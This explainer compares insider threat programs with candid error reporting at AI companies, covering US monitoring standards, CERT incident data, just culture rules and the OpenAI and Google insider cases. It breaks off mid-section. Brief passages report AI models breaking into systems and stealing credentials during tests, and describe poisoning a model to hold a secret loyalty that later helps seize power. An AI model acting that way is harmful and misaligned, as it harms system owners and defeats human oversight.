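# Insider Threat Programs and Candid Error Reporting at AI Companies

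## What insider threat programs and error reporting are

An insider threat program is a standing team, with its own rules and tools, that looks for and responds to people with authorized access who may cause harm. Governments and companies run these programs to stop theft, espionage and sabotage. In error reporting, staff tell their employer or a neutral body about mistakes and near misses so that others can avoid them. An AI company needs both, and both depend on the same employees.

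Suppose an engineer at an AI company discovers that last week she accidentally copied a folder of training code and internal notes to a storage area that outside contractors can open. No alarm went off and no colleague has noticed. The security team would want to know immediately, because someone may take the folder and because a person preparing to steal files might make the same copy. The safety team would also want to know, mainly to learn why the mistake was so easy to make. Perhaps the two storage areas have nearly identical names, and next month the same confusion will send a dangerous dataset to the wrong place. The engineer has to decide whether to report her mistake before she knows whether the company will treat her as a possible suspect, as the security team would, or as a useful witness, as the safety team would.

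Small errors of this sort have already had effects outside the companies. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real systems during routine security tests, stolen login credentials and uploaded malware. The models had internet access because of a "misunderstanding" with an outside evaluator, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). The person who sets up such a test may be the only one who could notice a wrong setting.

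### Malicious, careless and mistaken insiders

An insider is a person who has or had authorized access to an organization's systems, premises or information. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), counts contractors, vendors and repair staff as insiders along with employees. The term does not depend on intent. The British security authority NPSA reviewed the research literature and found that most definitions of "insider" are based on access and do not mention malice.

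Definitions of "insider threat" mostly don't require intent to harm. US government policy, reproduced in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, defines an insider threat as the threat that an insider will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. CISA's definition for its own department also includes the words "wittingly" and "unwittingly". If an AI company copied this wording into its policy, the program would cover the engineer with the misplaced folder, although she meant no harm.

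CISA's guidance separates these insiders by what they knew and wanted. A malicious insider acts for personal gain or out of a grievance, such as a missed promotion. A careless insider knows the rules but ignores them, for example by letting a stranger follow him through a secure door or repeatedly dismissing prompts to install a security patch. A mistaken insider makes an error, such as mistyping an email address and sending a confidential document to a competitor. The usual term for both careless and mistaken insiders is "unintentional insiders." *Our Approach*, from the US research organization MITRE, adds people whom an adversary has tricked in a way that no training had yet covered.

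These distinctions matter because the sensible response differs. *What Is Your Definition of Insider Threat*, from the security training company SANS, likens the person who pursues malicious insiders to a hunter and suggests that a separate team might do that work. With everybody else, the job is to help, mainly by making security simpler. But all the categories describe a state of mind, and a security team starts from an act. Its main tools are user activity monitoring and behavioral indicators. User activity monitoring means recording what an identified person does on a device or network so that somebody can review it. Behavioral indicators are conduct or circumstances that the team treats as signs of raised risk, such as a grievance or unusual working hours. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's web page *Insider Threat* says that programs "target anomalous activities,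 not individuals". The engineer's copy is an anomalous activity. Often only she can say whether she knew about the contractors' access and skipped the check because she was in a hurry, which would be careless, or was confused by the names, which would be a mistake.

### Self-reports, whistleblowing and reporting a colleague

A self-report is a person's voluntary account of their own mistake. Whistleblowing is disclosing wrongdoing or danger that others are responsible for, often people senior to the whistleblower. Reporting a colleague, in an insider threat program, means telling the security team that a coworker is behaving suspiciously. Each carries a different risk for the speaker, though all three are easily grouped under a heading like "speaking up". A whistleblower risks retaliation from the people she accuses. An employee who reports a colleague may be wrong or become known as an informer,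 but he isn't inviting an investigation of himself. The engineer who reports a copy she made provides evidence against herself, even though she would probably have faced no consequences if she had stayed silent.

US rules for government insider threat programs treat whistleblowing, reports about others, and admissions of one's own mistakes differently. Executive Order 13587, which established these programs, forbids the bodies it created from trying to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing. The standards that followed require training on how to report suspicious activity by others. The texts that the National Counterintelligence and Security Center reproduces contain no comparable clause for an employee who admits a mistake.

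For the same reason, evidence about one kind of report does not carry over to another. If a survey found that monitored employees were less willing to expose their managers, that would be some evidence about fear of retaliation, but not about whether the engineer would mention her folder. A rise in tips about colleagues would be even weaker evidence, since people can report one another often without ever reporting themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Some staff had raised concerns internally about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Because those warnings were about how the company ran its security, they are not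 evidence that anyone there felt free to admit a mistake of their own.

Two more terms describe what makes self-reports likely or unlikely. A just culture is a policy under which an organization does not punish honest errors but does punish recklessness and intended harm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines the term for aviation. Under its definition, front-line staff are not punished for acts and decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. This boundary differs from CISA's. A pilot or engineer can be careless without being grossly negligent, and somebody has to decide afterwards which mistakes a person with her training could fairly have made. The value of a just culture policy therefore depends largely on how much staff trust whoever makes that decision.

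The Luxembourg government's *Just Culture* explains that lawmakers restrict the use of aviation safety reports because many safety events come to light only if the people involved report them. It says nobody should use the reports for anything except safety, especially not to assign blame or liability. This kind of rule is a use limitation, which bars information gathered for one purpose from being used for another, such as discipline.

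Such rules aim to prevent a chilling effect, in which people avoid doing things that are allowed, or even wanted, because they fear the consequences. If the engineer were affected this way, she would move the folder back, say nothing, and hope that no contractor had opened it. A company that counts its error reports cannot easily see this happening, because a falling count may mean fewer mistakes or fewer admissions.

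### What an AI company stands to lose

AI companies have two main reasons to worry about insiders, and the more familiar is theft. A trained AI model consists largely of learned numbers, called model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The research organization RAND (2024) explained that weights are attractive to thieves because producing them takes enormous amounts of data and computation. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief would pay only the running cost and could use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. OpenAI was already writing of "insider threat safeguards" for its unreleased weights in an October 2023 post quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic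 and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

Weights run to terabytes, and RAND's researchers expected that size to make unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. The know-how behind a model is much harder to watch. In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a valuable training technique can be compact enough to leak in a conversation or a conference talk. They rate inadvertent leaks by employees as a major risk that technical controls alone cannot address. They don't recommend a particular level of protection, but formal insider threat programs first appear at the third of their five security levels. The engineer's folder of code and notes is the same kind of asset as this know-how. For such assets, a company depends rather heavily on people reporting what they have let out.

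The other worry is sabotage. Banerjee, in a post for The Substrate, a newsletter on compute policy, describes model sabotage as degrading a model's performance by poisoning it, or corrupting what it learns from. Because an AI model learns its behavior from training data, rather than following instructions a developer wrote and a colleague can read, a saboteur can add bad examples without leaving obvious traces in the finished model. Poisoning can also give a model hidden goals. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, considers an attacker who instills a secret loyalty in an advanced system so that it will later help him seize power, and it includes AI company employees among the possible attackers. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists insider threat programs among the defenses, along with strict access controls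 and tamper-proof logs.

CISA raises the same concern in its revised guide for employers, released in September 2026. The guide warns that insiders with privileged access could poison training data, alter a model's parameters or expose sensitive information through unapproved AI tools, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). Employees can also expose information this way without malice, and they can corrupt data or parameters by mistake. An engineer who mislabels a batch of data, for example, can damage a training run, and this too may leave little trace in the finished model. An honest account from the engineer could save the company weeks of searching, or alert it to a fault it would otherwise never have looked for.

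### Where the two practices came from

The US government's current insider threat programs grew out of a leak. After WikiLeaks published classified US records in the summer of 2010, the government set up a committee to review how agencies handled such material, according to the White House's *Safeguarding the U.S. Government's Classified Information and Networks*. On October 7, 2011, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required every agency with classified networks to start a program and created a task force to write common standards, which followed in 2012. The Federation of American Scientists' *WikiLeaks Prompts Stronger Safeguards for Classified Info* called the response inevitable and predictable, and described the clause on whistleblowers as a "gesture". CISA published the first edition of its guide, which any organization can use, in 2020, according to Infosecurity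 Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

American aviation's national system for confidential error reporting began after TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way into Dulles Airport on December 1, 1974, and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed on the same approach. The crew reported the confusing chart to their company's new anonymous program, and United warned its other pilots, but it had no accepted way to get the warning quickly to other airlines, according to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996). The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, then paid for a national scheme and had NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, collect the reports. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted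 1,464 reports in the first three months. About 99 percent of the reporters gave their names, and many described rules they had accidentally broken. Not all the reports were self-reports, because the scheme also accepted reports of hazards that people had only observed.

### Three views

People who have thought about insiders disagree about how an AI company should use insider threat programs and error reporting. One camp would monitor employees closely. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that, after the discovery of the recording device at OpenAI, researchers argued that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. On this view, the possible loss is too large for a company to wait for people to come forward, especially those who mean harm.

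Others hold that suspicion leads employees to hide mistakes. Their case rests partly on the base rate, which here is the share of employees who are spies or saboteurs. If that share is very small, most of the people an alarm flags will probably be innocent, and everyone else will see how the company treats them and expect the same. MITRE, drawing on its work with organizations, warns that staff who make a genuine mistake but are treated as negligent are more likely to feel helpless and stop being vigilant.

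A third group would prevent harm by treating staff well, which security researchers call positive deterrence. It aims to lower insider risk through fair treatment and support, whereas the usual approach relies on monitoring and punishment. Much of the argument concerns perceived organizational support, or how much employees believe their employer values them and cares about their well-being. *Malicious Insider Threats*, a research overview, suggests that better engagement at work may deter negligence, while honest mistakes call for better training or procedures. Supporters of positive deterrence also hope that employees who trust the company will have less reason to harm it or to hide mistakes, such as misplacing a folder.

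## How an insider threat program watches staff

The risk an insider threat program poses to an honest employee depends on what it records about her and who reads the records. The US government has published the fullest account of such programs, including its rules for agencies and much of its advice on following them. Most AI companies can ignore these documents, but those that do classified work can't. The manual for such contractors requires a program consistent with Executive Order 13587, according to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024).

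The 2011 order required each agency it covered to start an insider threat program, name a senior official and check its own compliance every year. The National Insider Threat Task Force, led by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, wrote 26 standards, which President Obama issued with a national policy in November 2012. The Task Force's guide explains how to meet each standard and draws on its assessments of more than 97 agencies. For agencies that want to go beyond these standards, the Task Force's 2018 *Insider Threat Program Maturity Framework* describes 19 features of an advanced program.

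### What an agency must do

The standards first require the head of the agency to appoint at least one senior official to run the program. That official writes its policy, reports every year on its results and problems, and limits who can open its records. The official must also consult the agency's lawyers and its privacy and civil liberties staff, and arrange for reviewers picked by the agency head to check whether the program obeys the rules. The Task Force recommends choosing reviewers from outside the program, to avoid groupthink.

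The program's staff need training in counterintelligence, privacy law, record handling and the agency's procedures for responding to a threat. They also have to know when to refer a case to the FBI. Section 811 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 1995 requires an agency to tell the FBI immediately if it learns that somebody may have disclosed classified information to a foreign power.

The rules on access to information largely determine how much a program can learn about staff. The agency's security office must share polygraph reports, building entry records, travel files, foreign contact reports, financial disclosures and files on security violations. The technical staff supply print logs and records of who used removable drives. Human resources provides payroll and disciplinary files. In its guide, the National Insider Threat Task Force suggests other useful personnel records, including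 performance evaluations, complaints about lateness, and substance abuse and mental health records. It also lists equal opportunity complaints, so an employee who formally objects to discrimination may be adding to the records that analysts search for signs of a grievance.

The files on security violations matter most for someone who has made a mistake. Suppose the engineer with the misplaced folder tells her company's security office what she did. The office may well log her account as a violation, and if it does, a program built on the government's model would have access to it.

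Government employees with clearances have to report certain facts about themselves, such as foreign travel and foreign contacts. Under the 2012 policy, which the National Counterintelligence and Security Center reproduces, the agency makes those reports available to the insider threat program, which uses them, together with data on unusual computer use, to assess the employees. The Task Force also recommends using border-crossing records, both to catch trips that employees didn't report and to add detail to the ones they did.

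The monitoring standards require an agency to be able to watch what users do on its classified networks. The agency can begin with one network but must eventually cover them all, according to *Insider Threat Minimum Standards*, a one-page overview from the National Insider Threat Task Force. All employees with clearances must sign an agreement that the agency may monitor them on any of its networks, classified or not, and that the results "could be used against them" in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. A banner on the screen repeats the warning.

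Cleared employees must also take training within 30 days of starting, and again every year. The training covers how foreign services recruit insiders, what suspicious behavior looks like and how to report it. The agency must provide an internal website with a secure way to send reports to the program. Reports need not be anonymous, but counterintelligence and law enforcement staff outside the program must not be able to see them. The Task Force explains that after a spy's arrest, colleagues have often said they had noticed something odd. Some had thought it too minor to mention or had not understood what it meant. Others did not know how to report it or did not want to look like a "snitch". Training that removes these reasons for keeping quiet about somebody else would do little for the engineer, who already knows whom to tell and worries about what will happen to her afterwards.

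Finally, the agency must bring all this information together, usually in an office called a hub, and have written procedures for responding to what the hub finds. It must document each matter and resolve it promptly. A small agency can comply with just a working group whose members bring paper files to a meeting.

### What the monitoring records

The Committee on National Security Systems, a government body, set the technical requirements for user activity monitoring in a February 2014 directive, CNSSD 504. The directive defines monitoring as the ability to observe and record what an individual does "at any time, on any device accessing U.S. Government information", as quoted in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017). Monitoring is meant to detect insider threats and support authorized investigations.

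In the Task Force's 2024 guide, a monitoring system must have five capabilities:

- recording keystrokes
- capturing the full content of applications, such as emails, chats, and data that a user imports or exports
- capturing images of the screen
- "file shadowing", which lets analysts follow a document even after somebody renames or moves it
- setting triggers that raise an alert when a user does something specified in advance

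DTEX, a company that sells monitoring software, lists the same first four but gives a different fifth, the ability to attribute the data to a particular user. Outsiders cannot easily tell which wording is current, because the National Insider Threat Task Force does not publicly release the latest version of the directive listed on its *NITTF Technical* page. That version dates from September 2016 and adds an annex on privileged users, such as system administrators.

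User activity monitoring records much more than the logs most organizations keep. An ordinary audit log would show that the engineer copied a folder to the contractors' storage area, and when. User activity monitoring could also show that she typed a name into a search box, chose the wrong one of two similar results, and then told a colleague in a chat that she had finished her backup. Such intrusive records might clear her by showing that she made a mistake, but they might equally include a private complaint about her manager that was on the same screen.

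A trigger is a set of logical conditions that software applies to a stream of data. Lawyers check that the triggers are legal, but the government doesn't publish them. The Task Force advises agencies to classify their monitoring plans and let only a few people know all the details. It especially advises keeping the advanced logic from information technology staff, because many of them have unusually wide access. Secrecy makes sense against a spy, because a spy who knew the triggers would stay just below the threshold. But it also means that an employee who has made an odd-looking mistake can't tell whether she has set off an alert.

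The Maturity Framework would extend monitoring from classified networks to all government devices and systems that cleared staff can access. It also recommends risk scoring, in which software uses behavioral and workplace factors to establish a baseline of normal conduct and flag people who depart from it. Some agencies already have tools that show a user's screen almost live. The Task Force still tells agencies to assure their staff that programs are "not to monitor people", which is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of monitoring, because that definition is about recording an individual.

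Only authorized program staff are supposed to see the results. Most agencies have them sign nondisclosure agreements, and some store the data on a separate private network. Several also assign supervisors, colleagues or outside staff to review the analysts' own activity, a practice the Maturity Framework calls "watch the watcher". This review is warranted because program staff may themselves be threats. *From trusted insider to threat* (2025), a Nextgov opinion piece, reports that on May 29, 2025, authorities arrested an information technology specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's own insider threat division. He had allegedly tried to pass handwritten notes drawn from top secret material to someone he believed was a foreign agent. Copying by hand leaves no file transfer for a monitoring tool to record.

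The Nextgov piece called for an update to CNSSD 504. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reported that President Trump signed a policy in June 2026 that reestablished the committee behind the directive and made the director of the National Security Agency the national manager for national security systems. The committee may now revise the monitoring rules. The 2011 order and the 2012 standards seem unchanged.

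### One alert from start to finish

Suppose the engineer's company has adopted the government's model, and this time her copying sets off an alarm. The security team has set a trigger for any copying of training code to storage that outsiders can open, so the software sends an alert to the hub.

An analyst first checks whether the event was real and what exactly happened, a step the Task Force calls triage. If the alert still looks significant, the analyst combines it with other records of the engineer's job title, supervisor, start date, disciplinary history, travel, and building entry times. A personnel file might show that the engineer's job that week was to move data between storage areas. The Task Force notes that such context can explain an apparent anomaly and save everyone time. Good performance reviews and bonuses can also count in her favor.

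The same files can also count against her. If the company recently turned her down for a promotion, the analyst may read the copy as the act of a disappointed employee, even though she did the same thing with the folder. The Maturity Framework recommends having behavioral scientists on hand to notice unconscious bias and propose other explanations. The Task Force also wants analysts to be trained in unconscious bias.

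Some programs open a preliminary inquiry when an alert passes the agency's threshold. Program staff or trained investigators conduct the inquiry, and they may interview the person flagged. In a government agency, the interviewer would usually begin with a Garrity warning, named after a 1967 Supreme Court case. Using the standard text, the interviewer tells the employee that the interview is voluntary, that she can decline to answer questions if the answers might implicate her in a crime, and that the agency won't discipline her solely for refusing. The interviewer also tells her that the agency may take her silence into account and that anything she says may become evidence against her. The same terms apply to an innocent person who wants to explain a mistake. A private company would not normally give the warning, since it grew out of law on government employers.

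If an inquiry finds signs of a disclosure to a foreign power, the case goes to the FBI, which can use tools the agency lacks, such as surveillance warrants. Lesser matters may go to the security office, human resources, the inspector general or the employee assistance office, which supports staff with personal problems. None of these offices exists mainly to find out why a mistake was easy to make. If the hub closes the engineer's case as an honest error and does nothing more, the two storage areas may keep their nearly identical names.

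A case stays on file after it is closed. The standards require a record of every matter and of the response. The National Insider Threat Task Force argues in the Maturity Framework for keeping a history even of inquiries that staff resolved quickly, because an accumulation of indicators "may suggest a pattern of activity" that deserves another look. That makes sense for catching a thief who takes a little at a time. But an employee who has admitted several small errors could end up with a longer file than a colleague who made just as many and kept quiet.

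By contrast, some of the Task Force's privacy advice describes a safeguard for more intrusive monitoring. Programs would delete sensitive information after a fixed period unless someone had determined that it related to an insider threat, and a senior official would have to approve any extension. The National Archives sets how long agencies keep insider threat records. DTEX says CNSSD 504 requires the monitoring data itself to be kept for at least five years.

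### What Carnegie Mellon learned from past cases

Companies that want advice written for any organization often turn to the CERT program at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has studied insiders since 2001. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), the seventh edition of the program's manual, draws on more than 3,000 publicly disclosed incidents in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. Among the cases where the researchers recorded an industry, 28 percent of the victim organizations were in finance and insurance and 6.5 percent were in information technology.

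Several of the manual's 22 recommended practices concern monitoring. An organization should watch for suspicious or disruptive behavior from the hiring process onward, control privileged users especially closely, and monitor remote access from every device, including phones. It should also establish a baseline of normal behavior for its networks and its people, and combine information from several sources to spot departures from that baseline. This is broadly the government's model, though a company can decide how much of it to adopt.

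Other practices limit the harm an insider can do without anyone having to judge their character. These include "separation of duties", which means no one can complete a sensitive action alone, and "least privilege", which means people can reach only what their jobs require. If the engineer's account had lacked permission to write to the contractors' storage, her mistake would have produced only an error message. Controls on system changes and reliable backups also help, whether someone damaged a file out of malice or fatigue. Another practice is to organize work to minimize stress and mistakes, and another is to use positive incentives, which are part of the case for positive deterrence.

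Gardner and colleagues also counted how people carried out the incidents, their concerning behaviors, and the stressors, which are events that put pressure on the insider. The most common stressor was dismissal, in 375 incidents, followed by resignation in 245. A change of position inside the organization appeared in 55. The most common concerning behavior was going to work for a competitor, in 89 incidents, ahead of disgruntlement in 57 and suspicious foreign travel in 55.

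In a typical theft, on these figures, an employee accepts a job with a competitor, resigns, and takes information with them. Email was the most common route, used in 141 incidents, followed by removable drives (90), paper (80), the web (61) and speech (42). Code, training notes and know-how can be sent by email, but model weights are far too big. Paper and speech are also hard to monitor, since a tool that records device activity may detect a document being printed but won't pick up a conversation.

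Sabotage seems to fit a different story, in which someone who has lost his job, or expects to, still has access and damages what he leaves behind. The saboteurs in the collection most often modified critical data (135 incidents) or deleted it (91). Fewer attacked a service to make it unavailable (79) or inserted malicious code (42). Data modification is a concern for an AI company because altered training data may be hard to notice. Both stories are somewhat speculative, because the researchers' published counts of stressors combine thefts, frauds and sabotage and don't show how many saboteurs had just lost their jobs.

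CISA's revised guide for employers also adds material on managing "adverse employee separations", as well as on visitor screening, access control, remote work, and the use of AI to deceive people inside an organization, according to Edwards (2026), in *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*.

The CERT collection includes only people whom courts found to have done something wrong, so it can show which warning signs culprits had in common but not how many innocent employees showed the same signs. Many people resign or join a competitor every year, for example, and most of them take nothing. Measuring how accurately such signs pick out the guilty requires tests on groups that include both guilty and innocent employees.

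### Warning signs that honest people also show

Even without such tests, the published lists can be compared with how the engineer would look in the hours after her mistake. The table does this for the main signs, and its last column is a judgment about what an honest person would probably do. The Task Force's technical signs come from a federal instruction on audit logs, which lists them as events that may indicate a violation. Its personnel signs come from the records the Task Force suggests that programs consult. CISA's signs come from its *Managing Insider Threats*, which advises on how to handle a "person of concern".

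| Sign | Named by | Would an honest person who has just made a mistake show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading, uploading or printing to local devices | Task Force | Yes, if the mistake was a misplaced file or if she saves evidence of what happened |
| Using special access after hours | Task Force | Yes, if she stays late to repair the damage |
| Rebooting or resetting a system | Task Force | Yes, this is a normal repair |
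| Using access or programs without authorization | Task Force | Sometimes, for example if someone set the permissions wrongly |
| Malicious code on her device | Task Force | Yes, if someone tricked her into opening it |
| Switching off the audit log | Task Force | Rarely, unless that was the mistake |
| Disciplinary records or poor evaluations | Task Force | Sometimes, if her employer punished earlier mistakes |
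| Money trouble, such as garnished pay | Task Force | Only by coincidence |
| Modifying or deleting critical data | Gardner and colleagues | Yes, either as the mistake or as an attempt to undo it |
| A recent change of position | Gardner and colleagues | Yes, since people new to a job are more likely to err |
| Disgruntlement | Gardner and colleagues | Not because of the mistake, though worry may look similar |
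| Joining a competitor, suspicious travel, conflicts of interest or stealing property | Gardner and colleagues | Only by coincidence |
| Interest, motive and ability to do harm | CISA | Ability only |

Honest mistakes and deliberate acts overlap mostly in their technical signs. Both leave nearly the same traces in a log, and a hurried attempt to fix a mistake leaves more. If the engineer moves her folder back at eleven at night, she looks more suspicious than if she had left it alone. The personal signs overlap less, but they are also weaker evidence because they describe an employee's life in general and have no particular connection to the folder.

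CISA's test is narrower, because its advice on close, continuous monitoring applies when an assessment suggests that someone has interest, motive and ability together. An engineer at an AI company always has the ability, so the result would depend on how the assessors judge her motives. They could learn a good deal about those motives from a prompt and honest report of an error, provided they treat it as evidence in her favor.

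### Mistakes, whistleblowers and privacy

The definitions in the government's documents cover mistakes, but the documents discuss them little beyond that. The Task Force's guide is mostly about malicious insiders. One of its few references to unintentional errors concerns the program's own staff, who must know the consequences of mishandling, intentionally or not, the data they collect. CISA discusses error more openly. MeriTalk's *CISA Publishes Insider Threat Management Resource* reported that in January 2026 the agency released an infographic on deliberate harm and unintentional mistakes, and warned that "simple human errors can open the door" to adversaries. On the same day, CISA published advice on assembling a team with varied expertise, which Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* described as relevant well beyond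 critical infrastructure.

Classifying an error as a threat does not settle what will happen to an employee who admits making one. Like the executive order and the 2012 standards, the Task Force's guide and Maturity Framework do not protect self-reports. They have no clause that makes a prompt admission count in an employee's favor or stops an agency from using it to discipline her. The Maturity Framework comes closest, as it encourages "open discussion about organizational vulnerabilities", including the risks of the technology that people use. It also suggests telling staff anonymized stories in which a report led to help for a troubled person, though this suggestion concerns reports by colleagues.

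An agency could still write such a protection itself, because the standards are a minimum and agencies may add anything that doesn't conflict with them. The agreement that employees sign says only that monitoring results could be used against them, so an agency can promise not to use the results that way in certain cases. Such promises would have limits, since no agency could offer, for instance, to keep a possible disclosure to a foreign power from the FBI. An AI company would have more freedom in its unclassified work.

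The written rules give whistleblowers more protection. The order bans attempts to detect or deter lawful whistleblowing, and the later documents repeat the ban. The Task Force wants whistleblower protection officials involved in designing a program, and it warns that nobody may use an inquiry to retaliate. It distinguishes whistleblowing from leaking by whether the law allows the recipient to receive the disclosure. But the order also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a whistleblower who believes that a program has singled her out must rely on the separate whistleblower statutes.

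The standards' privacy protections mainly restrict who may see the data, and are much looser about what the agency may do with it. According to the banner shown to users, employees have no expectation of privacy on a government network, and the agency may use what it records in several kinds of proceedings. A use limitation would rule out some of those uses, regardless of how few people had access to the data. The Task Force does recommend that programs not collect information that relates solely to protected activities such as religion or speech, and that they consider requiring a human to review any decision that could harm an employee.

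European law comes closer to a real limit on use. Under the purpose limitation principle in the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers private employers, an organization that collects personal data for one stated purpose may not process it further in a way incompatible with that purpose. Gardner and colleagues list this among the challenges for insider risk programs, because human resources and other departments often gathered their records for different reasons. An AI company with staff in Europe would have to consider whether it may give those records to its security team. If it set up a channel for admitting mistakes and told staff the channel was only for safety, the same principle would make it harder to turn the reports over to investigators later.

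## The case for close monitoring at AI companies

The monitoring that the US government requires is intrusive, and people who want AI companies to adopt something like it mostly don't deny this. They think an AI company has too much to lose to do without it. Prosecutors, security researchers and some of OpenAI's former employees have each made parts of the case, which comes to four premises and a conclusion:

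1. Model weights, and the know-how behind them, are worth stealing.
2. Insiders can get past defenses built for outsiders.
3. Nobody can undo a theft.
4. Trust and voluntary reports do not catch a person who means harm.
5. So a company must watch its staff, and it must check an apparent mistake before believing the explanation.

The premises are in better shape than the conclusion.

### What a thief gains and a company can't recover

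Few people dispute that AI companies hold things worth stealing. Someone who copies a model's weights gets the model for the price of running it. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the company said in a filing with US securities regulators that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. These attempts had already happened, unlike many of the risks that companies list in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic also warned that governments and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. A background check can't detect pressure that starts after hiring, so this is a reason to keep monitoring employees.

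Stolen weights lose value as newer models replace them, often within months. Know-how probably stays valuable longer, because a good training technique can be used for the next model too.

Theft of this kind is also permanent. A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent transfer, but even if a court orders a thief to delete a copied file, nobody can be sure that he didn't keep another copy. The owner may not even notice the theft, because copying leaves the original in place. Supporters of monitoring conclude that a company has to stop the copying, or at least catch it before the copy goes any further.

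The same point supports error reporting. Perhaps no contractor has yet opened the folder that the engineer copied to the contractors' storage area. The company can still prevent the loss if she speaks up today, but it may be too late if she keeps quiet and the security team finds the copy in a month.

### The recording device at OpenAI

The best-known recent case is at OpenAI. On about September 30, 2026, staff found an audio recorder plugged into the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). It was hidden in toilet paper, and OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days. On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors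 charged him with one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has not been tried and is presumed innocent.

*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) gives the fullest account of the FBI's affidavit. The device was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card slot. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, which OpenAI used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. The FBI says that about six weeks before the device was discovered, Alfozan asked an AI tool used by OpenAI employees which rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met outside partners. In late September, somebody used a chatbot account linked to his wife, whom prosecutors have not charged, to get help building an audio recorder and encrypting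 its memory card.

OpenAI had no camera in the room when the device was installed, but cameras elsewhere in the offices recorded Alfozan nearby on ten days in September. The room had a camera by October 5, and that afternoon it filmed a man looking behind the television. The FBI identifies the man as Alfozan. The same day, Alfozan left a bag in a printer room. Security staff opened it, found his wallet, his ID and a second recording board, and removed the board. He later wrote to the company that someone had stolen several items from the bag. The items he listed included cash, a credit card and headphones, but not a circuit board.

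OpenAI says it used its own AI models in the investigation to "understand the device and where it had come from" (reported by BBC News and repeated in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*, 2026). This may have helped point to a suspect, but the evidence that the FBI has described as tying the device to Alfozan is mainly video footage, chatbot records and the bag. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

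Prosecutors have since said they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI in September (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). They also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential material (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). According to a court filing cited in AsiaOne, he searched for internal documents on executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyers say prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. One of them had earlier called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI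 engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, 2026).

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk, Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported. On November 24, Tse approved Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on December 3. Jury selection is due to start on January 20, 2027.

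If the allegations are true, the case shows that insiders can get past defenses built for outsiders, since a firewall doesn't stop an employee from walking to the conference room. It is weaker support for watching everybody all the time. Staff found the device by looking behind a television, and most of the evidence against Alfozan came from a camera in one room and from records that investigators checked after they suspected a crime. His questions to the internal tool are the evidence that continuous monitoring might have caught in time, but by mid-October OpenAI had not told Gioino whether those questions had triggered an alert.

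### A false explanation at Google

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. He took technical information rather than model weights, mainly details of the chips Google uses to train AI models and the software that makes thousands of those chips work together. He had founded a technology company in China while still working at Google.

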